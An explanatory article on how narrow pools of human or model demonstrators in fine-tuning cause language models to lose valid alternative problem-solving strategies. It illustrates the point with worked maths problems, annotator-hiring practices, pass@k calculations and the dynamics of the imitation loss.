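# Narrow demonstrator pools in fine-tuning and the loss of valid alternative strategies

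## Demonstrations, demonstrators and valid strategies

Developers often train AI models to imitate demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task done well. The people or models that supplied the demonstrations form the demonstrator pool. Many tasks have more than one valid strategy, but if all the demonstrators use the same one, the demonstrations show only that one. After training, the model may use that strategy almost always, even if it used several before.

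A valid strategy is any way of doing a task that reaches an acceptable result, even if no demonstrator uses it. The clearest examples come from mathematics, because anyone can check the answer and the strategies have names.

### One problem, three strategies

Consider the problem of finding the largest value of x + y for real numbers x and y that satisfy x² + y² = 2. The answer is 2, which x = y = 1 achieves, and the main task is to prove that no larger value is possible. We write s for x + y.

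The algebraic method is to substitute y = s − x into the equation, which gives 2x² − 2sx + s² − 2 = 0. A real x exists only if the discriminant, 16 − 4s², is not negative, so s² ≤ 4.

The geometric strategy is to picture the equation as a circle of radius √2 around the origin and x + y = s as a straight line at distance |s|/√2 from the origin. The line meets the circle only if |s|/√2 ≤ √2, so again s cannot exceed 2.

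Another argument uses symmetry. If (x, y) lies on the circle, then so does (y, x), and both points have the same sum s. Their midpoint is (s/2, s/2). The midpoint of two points on a circle never lies outside it, so 2(s/2)² ≤ 2, which gives s² ≤ 4.

A model that can produce only the geometric solution still gets full marks here, so the loss of the other strategies may not show until the model fails a similar problem. If the condition is changed to x² + xy + y² = 3, the curve becomes a tilted ellipse, and the argument about distance from the centre of a circle no longer applies. The discriminant argument still works almost word for word (x² − sx + s² − 3 = 0, so 12 − 3s² ≥ 0 and s ≤ 2), and so does the symmetry argument.

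*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) reports a similar case. A model trained by reinforcement learning produced sixteen solutions to a problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. All sixteen were correct and treated the problem as one about a circle. A second model, whose training deliberately included alternative solutions, mostly did the same but used the discriminant once. It also got two of its sixteen attempts wrong through calculation errors while using the circle approach, which shows that the more uniform model can be more accurate. Demonstrators do not explain the difference between the two models, so the example illustrates a missing strategy without establishing its cause.

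In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two solutions as different strategies when they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, in how they set the problem up, or in the viewpoint they take (coordinates rather than classical geometry, for example). They print six correct solutions to a problem that gives a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and asks for the length of CD, the line that bisects the angle at C. The answer is 4√10. All six solutions use the angle bisector theorem to show that D is at distance 4 from B. Four then apply a standard formula for the length of a bisector, one applies Stewart's theorem, and one applies the law of cosines.

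None of the six takes what is probably the shortest route. The triangle has a right angle at B, so CD is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 4 and 12, and CD² = 160 by Pythagoras. (Two of the six mistakenly put the right angle at A, but they never use it.) The problem determines which strategies are valid, and any collection of written solutions contains only a sample of them. *The state of South African mathematics education* distinguishes between the "solution spaces" of a person working alone, a group working together and expert mathematicians. A demonstrator pool also has a solution space, which can leave out valid strategies.

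### How a model comes to imitate

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining fits those probabilities to an enormous body of text, which for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, was about six trillion tokens. A pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned is called a base model. It was trained on solutions by many authors, and its outputs tend to reflect that variety. For example, the six triangle solutions all came from a single base model, Qwen3-8B-Base.

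Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt x with a response y. Training raises π(y | x), the probability that the model gives to y after x, one token at a time. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(y | x) over the demonstrations.

Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning. *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation learning (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), describes a person moving a robot's arm by hand while the robot records its joint angles and torques. Training then fits a policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in each observed state s. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(a | s), which is the fine-tuning loss in different notation.

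The demonstrator is often another model, called a teacher model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the developers of the "Think" version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million reasoning traces as demonstrations, from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Developers usually then apply preference tuning, which uses comparisons showing which of two outputs is better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that an automatic check finds correct.

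A program gets an answer from the finished model by sampling, which means picking each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.6, the setting Karouzos and colleagues used in their experiments, if there are two options with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the less likely one drops to about 0.09. Near T = 0, the program almost always picks the most likely token. High temperatures make rare strategies appear more often, but also rare mistakes, so the best setting depends on how many attempts the user can make. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on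 Code*, found that a small code-writing model did best at 0.2 when it had one attempt and at 0.8 when it had a hundred.

### What makes a pool narrow

A pool can be narrow because it has few members, like the two teachers of Olmo 3 Think, or because its members all work alike. Fifty annotators who learned the circle method from one textbook will all demonstrate that method. Even a varied pool can produce a narrow dataset. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Path Divergence* that datasets for training mathematical reasoning typically pair each problem with one solution. A demonstrator who knows three methods then records only one of them for any given problem.

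Recording more solutions to a problem often adds no new strategies. Ju and colleagues filtered a dataset with sixteen solutions per problem down to 1,600 clear problems, each with at least ten usable solutions. They had a language model judge how much the solutions to each problem differed. For 58% of the problems, every solution followed essentially the same strategy.

Some of those problems may have had no second strategy worth using. To estimate how often alternatives exist, Lee and colleagues had one model propose four approaches to each problem and a smaller model try to solve the problem by each. They kept the problems where at least three distinct approaches led to a correct answer, which were 0.7% of GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 32.9% of MATH and 48.6% of the harder OlympiadBench. The GSM8K figure is low partly because the procedure first discards problems with very short solutions.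 The ordering is still plausible, and a narrow pool leaves out no valid strategies when a problem has only one natural method.

Pools also vary in quality, which is separate from variety in strategy. Burnwal and colleagues sort demonstration sets by whether they come from a single expert, from experts who perform at different levels, or from experts with different skills, such as crawling, walking and trotting. Only the third kind brings new strategies by definition, and adding weaker demonstrators to a pool may add only mistakes.

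### Three changes that look alike

Researchers call a large drop in the variety of a model's outputs to the same prompt "diversity collapse". The term covers largely unrelated changes, all of which can be illustrated with the circle problem.

Suppose that some of a base model's sixteen answers are 2√2, based on the reasoning that x and y can each reach √2, but overlooking that they can't both do so at once. Training that removes this error makes the answers less varied, but nothing valuable is lost. If every solution after training also restates the problem, proceeds in numbered steps and puts the answer in a box, the wording has been standardised, but a reader can still find all three arguments. The loss that matters here is that the discriminant and symmetry arguments stop appearing, although both are correct.

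A single score for variety mixes these together. Karouzos and colleagues separated out errors by comparing the variety of all outputs with the variety of the correct ones alone. About 83% of the fall in variety remained among correct outputs on a test of following instructions, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and under 10% on one programming benchmark. So the removal of mistakes can explain nearly all of the fall or very little of it. But their measure compares the meaning of whole answers, so the fall that remains can still include changes in presentation as well as lost strategies. Lee and colleagues use the term "approach-level diversity" for variety in the strategies of correct solutions, and measuring it takes some care.

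### What a lost strategy costs

Many users can sample several answers from a model, particularly when a program can check each one. The usual measure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct samples out of 200, the estimate of pass@16 is 0.154. Putting the observed success rate of 0.01 into the simpler formula as p gives 0.149, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025)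 proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples.

If only strategy B solves a problem, and B always works on it, a model that picks B with probability 0.2 will solve the problem at least once in sixteen samples with probability 1 − 0.8^16, or 0.97. If training has lowered the probability of picking B to 0.01, the probability of solving the problem drops to 1 − 0.99^16, or 0.15, and the model would need about 355 samples to get back to 0.97. If the model carries out B correctly only half the time, the two probabilities for sixteen samples become 0.81 and 0.08.

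A test that allows one attempt per problem barely detects the loss of a valid strategy. Suppose strategies A and B both solve 90 of 100 problems, and only B solves the other 10. When the probability of using B falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the expected score with one attempt falls from 92% to 90%, while the score with sixteen attempts falls from 99.7% to 91.5%. Fine-tuning usually also removes some mistakes, which could easily turn the small decline in the one-attempt score into a gain.

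Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) stress in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k depends only on p, so it cannot show how the correct answers are spread over strategies. For example, both of Duan and Thomson's models count as having solved their circle problem. A lost strategy lowers pass@k only on problems where the remaining strategies do badly.

Such problems seem common enough to matter, at least among those with several workable approaches. Lee and colleagues tested this with sets of sixteen solutions that differed only in how many approaches they covered, holding the expected quality of a single solution constant. Going from one approach to four raised pass@16 from 69.3% to 77.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 81.7% to 86.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 83.9% to 89.2% for GPT-4o-mini. These are small or older models, and a stronger model supplied the approaches. When GPT-4o-mini generated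 its own, the gain shrank to about two points.

The gain comes from hedging. Suppose that on some problem one strategy never works and another works one time in five, and nobody knows in advance which is which. Picking one at random and trying it sixteen times succeeds with probability 0.49, while trying each eight times succeeds with probability 0.83. Splitting the attempts is never worse on average than picking one strategy at random. Its chance of failure is the geometric mean of the failure chances of the two strategies used alone, whereas picking at random gives their arithmetic mean, which is never smaller.

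Losing alternative strategies can do harm even when the first answer is right. A model that gives the circle argument on every request is of little use to a student who has not yet learned the equation of a circle and needs the algebra. A common way to pick a final answer is to sample several and take the most frequent, but agreement is not good evidence when the samples all tend toward the same mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that a majority vote over sixteen samples scored lower than a single answer, because the samples settled on the same misconception. This happened with all the models they tested, so a narrow demonstrator pool cannot be the only source of shared errors.

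## How the choice of demonstrators leaves strategies out of the data

Much of the narrowing happens before training starts, when a developer decides which demonstrators to hire, what to tell them and which of their answers to keep. Few developers publish these details, and the well-documented cases are mostly old or small. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, found fine-tuning data available for only two of twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download), Dolly and OLMo. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies choose and prepare annotators, found a fairly full account for OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022 but no further information for GPT-4 and its successors.

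### Hiring

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening test. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank several model outputs. They also scored each candidate's sample demonstrations on sensitive topics, looking for a 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. But they sought variety too, asking candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge so that the team would cover many of them.

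Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. Seventeen had an undergraduate or master's degree and fourteen were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American.

Selecting contractors who agreed with the researchers did not produce a group with more uniform preferences. Those who passed the test agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons between outputs, while a second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed on 77.3%. These figures measure only which answers people prefer, and two people with the same preferences may still write quite different answers.

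*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a good education and excellent English as the usual requirements for this kind of work. The market has since moved towards specialists. Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that supplies experts to AI developers, says it has more than five million people in its network, including physicians, lawyers, engineers and consultants, and pays them $4 million a day. Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, says their work includes supervised fine-tuning. According to gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, Mercor vets people before they start, and they often hold advanced degrees or have worked for firms such as Goldman Sachs.

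A network of this size covers many subjects, but the pool for any one kind of problem is much smaller. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer advanced questions. OpenAI then used their answers. People in the same field with the same credentials probably share many methods, and a search for the best-credentialed people may favour the methods taught at a few institutions. It is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

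### The chance of missing a strategy

Suppose 20% of the people qualified to solve a problem would use a particular strategy, and each demonstrator shows only the strategy they would naturally use. If a developer picks n people independently, the chance that none of them uses that strategy is 0.8^n, which is 0.33 for a pool of five and 0.012 for a pool of twenty.

People who come from one network are not independent picks. The beta-binomial distribution is a standard way to model this. Each network has its own rate of using the strategy, which varies from network to network around an average of p. Let ρ be the correlation between two members of the same network. The chance that a pool of n people from one network misses the strategy is then the product, for i from 0 to n − 1, of

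(b + i) / (a + b + i), where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, a is about 0.47 and b about 1.87. A correlation of 0.3 means that if one member uses the strategy, another member uses it with probability 0.44 instead of 0.2. The table gives the chance of a miss for several pool sizes. Its last column is for a developer who recruits five people from each of several unrelated networks.

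| Pool size | Independent members | One network | Unrelated networks of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next person lacks the strategy, given that everyone before them lacked it too. This chance is 0.80 for the first person, 0.86 for the second and 0.98 for the twentieth. If nineteen people don't use the strategy, probably hardly anyone in their network does, so the twentieth has only a 2% chance of using it. A single network would need about 23,000 members to be as likely as twenty independent people to include someone who uses the strategy.

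This example assumes a value of 0.3 and a beta distribution, which real networks need not follow. Still, under any model of this kind, adding similar people helps slowly, and adding a few people from elsewhere can help much more. The same reasoning applies to teacher models, since sixteen answers from one teacher often use the same strategy.

### Guidelines and their examples

Even a large pool can produce uniform demonstrations if everyone follows the same detailed rules. PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, was fine-tuned on about 77,600 pairs of prompts and responses, of which people had written or adapted about 38,100. Pęzik and colleagues report that more than 50 annotators worked on the project, all of them graduates. Most had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, and computer scientists handled the technical tasks. New annotators trained for four weeks, the team met every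 week, and a senior annotator with a doctorate reviewed each pair. The stated aim was to "maximize consistency and high quality".

The guidelines covered style and content as well as correctness. Responses had to be in formal Polish and follow separate rules for headings, lists and bold type. A comparison of two products had to open with a brief introduction, end with a summary and avoid evaluative statements. For a review, annotators had to collect facts such as the plot, awards and sales figures, and leave out any categorical verdict. Most of these rules standardise presentation, but the ban on categorical verdicts excludes a valid strategy, since a reviewer can reasonably argue that a film is bad.

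The guidelines required annotators to vary the prompts. Users in the dialogues could be informal and change the subject, for example, while the model's replies had to stay correct, neutral and polite. But the training loss covered only the replies, so the required variety affected what the models had to understand much more than what they learned to write.

Examples in the guidelines can narrow the data further, even when nobody intends them as rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks built partly by crowdworkers. The workers' instructions contained about eight examples on average. About 73% of those examples shared a simple word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the items the workers wrote. MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, has a section on duration. All the example questions for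 that section used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions collected, although "what is the duration of" would have worked just as well.

To test whether the dominant pattern was simply the natural way to ask, Parmar and colleagues compared what workers wrote for two of the benchmarks with and without examples in the instructions. The pattern was much rarer without examples. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, also cites evidence that task design strongly affects what annotators produce.

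Parmar and colleagues then trained models on only the items that fitted the pattern. The clearest result came from DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning about text passages, where the pattern was "how many" followed by words such as "yards" or "field goals". The model scored 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. Evidently the model had done badly on the other questions because its training data left them out, not because they were harder.

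The effect was smaller on the other six benchmarks, where scores for questions outside the pattern were on average about 16% lower with a small model and 8% lower with a larger one. Today's models are larger still and may be less sensitive. These patterns also concern how people phrase questions, so they don't directly show that annotators would copy the method of a worked solution in the guidelines. Annotators plausibly would, because a full solution gives them much more to copy than the first two words of a question.

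### Unusual answers and second solutions

Quality control often relies on agreement. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how Scale AI taught a task to a few trusted labellers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and mixed these items into freelancers' work to estimate how reliable each freelancer was. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback, describes a stricter practice in which researchers keep only labellers who agree closely with experts.

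These labellers judged outputs, so the effect on written demonstrations is indirect. Scale AI's check also excluded items on which the trusted labellers disagreed, so freelancers were not penalised for unusual opinions about those items. The risk is greater when a reviewer compares a whole solution with one reference solution, because a valid alternative then looks like a deviation.

Majority voting removes more strategies from the data. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites earlier findings that taking the majority label can systematically underrepresent the views of minority annotators. The same would happen to strategies. Suppose that five independent people solve each problem, using either a common strategy or one that 20% of solvers prefer, and the developer keeps only the strategy that most of the five used. The less common strategy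 is then kept for only 5.8% of the problems, even though it is valid for all of them and at least one of the five used it on 67%.

Usually each prompt gets only one demonstration, so there is no second solution to discard. InstructGPT's contractors wrote one demonstration for each of 12,845 prompts of their own and 1,533 customer prompts. The PLLuM guidelines likewise call for one correct response to each prompt. If 20% of demonstrators would use a strategy, it will be missing from about 80% of the problems where it would work, however many demonstrators there are. The model may still learn the strategy from the other 20% and apply it more widely, but it never sees two valid strategies for the same problem. Robotics datasets have a similar gap because they typically record one action per state.

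Collecting only one answer per prompt hardly matters for many prompts. Half of the demonstrations that InstructGPT's contractors wrote for their own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, which leaves little room for a choice of method. More is lost in expert work, where the expense also makes it more tempting to stop at one answer. In the project that The Information describes, each question took about two hours, or $200 at the hourly rate, so a second answer to every question would have doubled the bill.

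One of the questions in that project suggests a cheaper way to include several strategies in the data. It concerns experiments on variants in regulatory DNA, and the demonstrator must give the advantages and limitations of several approaches before making a recommendation for a particular budget. One person's answer to such a question contains several strategies and reasons for choosing among them.

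### What models learn from particular annotators

Narrow data matters more if training preserves the habits of the people who wrote it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) provided early evidence that it does. The paper used three datasets that recorded who wrote each example. Annotators wrote multiple-choice questions around a scientific fact for OpenBookQA, and questions that linked two everyday concepts for CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A small share of the annotators wrote most of the examples, especially in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

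Geva and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT-base to choose the correct answer or label. In their first experiment, they added the annotator's identity to each example, which should raise accuracy only if the habits of individual annotators carry useful information. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the small gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Next, they trained the model to identify who wrote each example, choosing among the five most productive annotators and "other". They measured success by F1, which combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model found with the share of its attributions that were right. A perfect score is 1. Scores for the top five annotators in CommonsenseQA ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The most productive annotator in OpenBookQA, who had written 24% of the examples, scored 0.8. In MNLI, all five scored below 0.5.

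In their last test, Geva and colleagues evaluated models on examples by annotators absent from training. For each dataset, they held out all the examples by one prolific annotator, or by a group of five less productive ones, and trained on the rest. They did this for five annotators and five groups, and compared each result with the result from a random split of the same size.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
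|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without identity | 52.2 | 53.6 | 82.9 |
| Accuracy with identity | 56.4 | 55.3 | 84.5 |
| Change for five unseen annotators, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| Change for one unseen annotator, in points | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |

Only OpenBookQA shows a consistent drop for the groups of five. Scores fell by more than 12 points for all five groups, although the test sets were small, roughly 44 to 131 questions, and results varied by several points between runs. The other results are mixed, partly because some annotators write easier questions than others.

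To test whether a prolific annotator's questions were hard or just unfamiliar, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that annotator's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just hard, this should have helped little. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed on MNLI, which has far more data and divides the work more evenly among annotators.

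A model can learn regularities that belong to particular annotators, and the problem is worse when a few people write most of a small dataset. But the experiments don't show that a model loses strategies, because nobody demonstrated how to solve the test items the annotators wrote, and the model only had to pick answers. For example, an annotator who tends to make the correct option longer than the others would give the model a useful clue without teaching it a method.

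In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied which crowdworker habits harm the data. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and logged the time and keystrokes for each question. They used the logs and the questions to measure signs of mental shortcuts, such as working fast, copying phrases from the passage or writing the correct option first. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

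Malaviya and colleagues then trained models on questions by the third of workers who relied most on shortcuts, and tested them on everyone else's. When a score combining the various signs of shortcut use was used to rank workers, accuracy was 83.4%, against 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions by randomly chosen workers. Accuracy was lower than with random workers for six of the seven ways of ranking them. The exception was word overlap among a worker's own questions, the closest of these to a measure of repetitiveness. Models trained on the most repetitive workers scored 86.9%, against 86.6% for the random choice. Low effort seems to have done more harm than repetition, although the random baseline for the repetition comparison varied by about two points between runs.

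Their results also give less support to the idea that unfamiliar annotators are a problem in themselves. Training on examples from a random group of annotators and testing on examples from others usually gave accuracy within one point of that from a split that ignored who wrote each example.

More recent work gets closer to demonstrations because the annotators explain their decisions. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets in which the same four people judged pairs of sentences and gave a reason each time. In one dataset, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two annotators might both notice that the sentences share words, but one would count this as enough to show that the second follows, while the other would object that it adds something unsupported.

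A classifier could identify which of four annotators had written a response 57% of the time from a single judgement and its explanation, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 such responses. Chen, Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on each annotator's responses. When they gave the classifier groups of outputs from these copies, it assigned the intended annotator an average probability of 0.85, compared with 0.24 before fine-tuning. The difference was hard to detect in a single output. Another model matched single outputs to the right annotator 30% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

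This is fairly direct evidence that a model fine-tuned on one person learns that person's pattern of judging and explaining. But the pattern includes writing habits as well as reasoning. After the researchers removed what simple style features could predict, the human annotators were still identifiable, though some of the differences between models became weaker. The experiment also measures only how well a model learns one annotator's pattern, not how much probability it still gives to the others' patterns.

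### The case for uniform guidelines

Strict guidelines exist mainly because people make mistakes. The PLLuM team began by adapting open datasets and found many of the samples simplistic or wrong. Malaviya and colleagues found that workers who relied heavily on shortcuts more often wrote questions that the passage could not answer. *RLHF Deciphered* warns that vague instructions can lower quality and introduce a systematic bias, so they do not ensure variety.

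Uniform answers are also easier to review. A senior annotator who has checked a hundred solutions by one method knows where the errors usually are, but a solution by an unfamiliar method may take longer to check than to write. A developer with a fixed budget may reasonably prefer a thousand reliable solutions by one method to a smaller, less reliable set that uses three methods.

Users also benefit from predictable output, for example in Polish e-mails. When the greeting ends with a comma, standard Polish style is to begin the next line with a lowercase letter, but real e-mails often follow the English convention and use a capital. Early PLLuM models alternated between the two. Fewer than 100 carefully written e-mail demonstrations, about 0.1% of the training set, were enough to teach the models the Polish convention and several others. Removing the alternative was the goal here, but an equally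 small and consistent set of demonstrations might also displace a method that somebody needs.

How much consistency adds to a model's overall ability is less clear. The largest PLLuM chat model scored 64.4 on a benchmark of Polish national exams, not far below the 67.1 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose developers reportedly used millions of examples for fine-tuning. But before fine-tuning, the PLLuM team trained its model on about 150 billion additional tokens, largely to improve its Polish, and it did not compare its fine-tuning corpus with a less consistent one.

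Much of the benefit comes from rules about correctness and presentation, which need not restrict the method. A developer could require correct algebra, numbered steps and a boxed answer from every annotator and still ask some to solve the circle problem without drawing a circle. As a related precaution, Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different sample of examples from a growing and varied collection. Everyone would then follow the same rules without having the same few examples to copy.

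## How imitation training suppresses strategies nobody demonstrated

The base model may have learned strategies in pretraining that none of the demonstrators used. Fine-tuning still makes these strategies less likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, and raising the probability of what the demonstrators did leaves less for everything else.

### Where the loss is lowest

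Take one prompt x, and let q(y | x) be the probability that a demonstration from the pool gives the response y. If demonstrator d supplies a share w_d of the demonstrations and gives response y with probability q_d(y | x), then q is the weighted average Σ w_d q_d. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y | x), which over many demonstrations approaches the cross-entropy:

−Σ q(y | x) log π(y | x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

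Here H(q) = −Σ q log q is the entropy of the pool, which measures how varied its responses are, and KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q log(q/π) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to π. The equation follows from writing log π as log q − log(q/π). The entropy doesn't depend on the model. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = q (because log t ≤ t − 1, with t = π/q). So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the pool's average.

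Suppose 80% of the demonstrators in a pool solve the circle problem from the first section by geometry, 20% use the discriminant and nobody uses symmetry. The model that minimizes the loss uses the three strategies with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

Researchers often call this loss mode-covering, a mode being a peak of a distribution. The name is accurate for strategies in the data, but the loss does not cover a valid strategy that no demonstrator used. The discriminant contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/π) to the divergence, where π is the probability the model gives it. This term grows without limit as π approaches zero, so the loss heavily penalizes a model that drops the discriminant. Symmetry contributes nothing at any probability, because q is zero for it.

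Keeping such a strategy raises the loss. If the model gives symmetry a probability of ε and divides the rest correctly between the other two, its loss is −log(1 − ε) above the minimum. Using natural logarithms, that is 0.22 for ε = 0.2 and 0.01 for ε = 0.01. Giving the wrong answer 2√2 the same probability would raise the loss by the same amount, since no demonstrator gave that either. Imitation removes mistakes and undemonstrated strategies by the same mechanism because the loss does not distinguish between them.

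Imitation therefore need not make a model less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev and Fithian (2026) measure variety by the chance that two independent outputs are the same. They show that fine-tuning on a limited sample can leave a model either less or more varied than the source of its data, depending on the model and the dataset. In all their experiments, more data brought the model's variety closer to the source's. A narrow pool of demonstrators should therefore make a model less varied, though a pool more varied than the base model could make it more so.

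### One training step

A simple model shows how training approaches the minimum. Each strategy i has a score z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Language models assign probabilities to tokens in the same way. The loss is −Σ q_i z_i + log Σ exp(z_j), and its derivative with respect to z_j is π_j − q_j, the model's probability for strategy j minus its probability in the data. Each training step subtracts this derivative, multiplied by the learning rate, from z_j.

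Suppose the base model uses the circle, the discriminant and symmetry with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every demonstration uses the circle. The derivatives are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a learning rate of 1, the circle's score rises by 0.5, while the discriminant's falls by 0.3 and symmetry's by 0.2. Multiplying the old probabilities by exp(0.5), exp(−0.3) and exp(−0.2) gives 0.824, 0.222 and 0.164, and dividing these by their sum gives the second row of the table.

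| | Circle | Discriminant | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After one step | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| After ten steps | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Base model, sampled at temperature 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| After one step, sampled at 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| After ten steps, sampled at 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

A single step cut the discriminant's probability by almost two fifths, although the demonstrations contained nothing against it. Its probability fell proportionally further than symmetry's because the downward push on each undemonstrated strategy's score equals the probability the model gives that strategy. The undemonstrated strategy with the highest probability under the base model therefore loses most of its lead.

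Sampling at a low temperature makes the effect much larger because it favors the strategies most common among the demonstrators. At temperature 0.6, the chance that sixteen samples include at least one symmetry argument is 0.90 for the base model and 0.05 after ten training steps.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with these dynamics. First, every alternative loses probability to the demonstrated token, however sensible it is. If the demonstration reads "I like coffee", training lowers the probability of "tea" along with that of tokens that make no sense there. Second, the process has no stopping point, because when all the data agree, the derivative reaches zero only when the alternatives have no probability left. Progress does become slow, and the tenth step in the example moves the probability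 by less than one percentage point.

Pretraining uses the same loss without these consequences because somewhere in trillions of tokens another author likes tea, and that example raises the probability of "tea" again. A narrow pool contains no such example for a strategy its demonstrators never used. If a fifth of the demonstrations used the discriminant, its score would stop falling once its probability reached 0.2.

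### What the toy model leaves out

A real language model scores tokens rather than whole strategies, and a strategy is a large set of token sequences that share an idea. The choice of strategy may come in the opening words ("Picture the circle") or only after several lines of algebra that suit more than one approach. Temperature also acts on tokens, so the last three rows of the table show only the direction and rough size of its effect. A learning rate of 1 on independent scores also has no counterpart in a real network, where the scores depend on billions of shared weights.

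In the toy model, a demonstration of one strategy always lowers the probability of all the others. Suppression can be weaker when strategies share weights. For example, the discriminant and symmetry arguments both end by bounding s², so a demonstration of one may make the model better at writing the other.

But shared weights also carry the suppression to prompts that are not in the data. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives their formula for a single training step on prompt x and its effect on another prompt x′:

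Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores on x, which is again π − q. K measures how similarly the scores on the two prompts respond to a change in the weights, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If K is near zero, the step on x barely changes the log-probabilities on x′.

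The argument about distance from the centre fails for the tilted ellipse x² + xy + y² = 3. If the base model starts with the same probabilities there as on the circle problem, and K passes on half of each change in score, one step of training on circle demonstrations moves the ellipse probabilities from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to about (0.59, 0.24, 0.17). The model becomes more likely to use that argument on the ellipse, even though the ellipse never appeared in its training data. The figure of one half is invented, and the real value depends on the network and the prompts.

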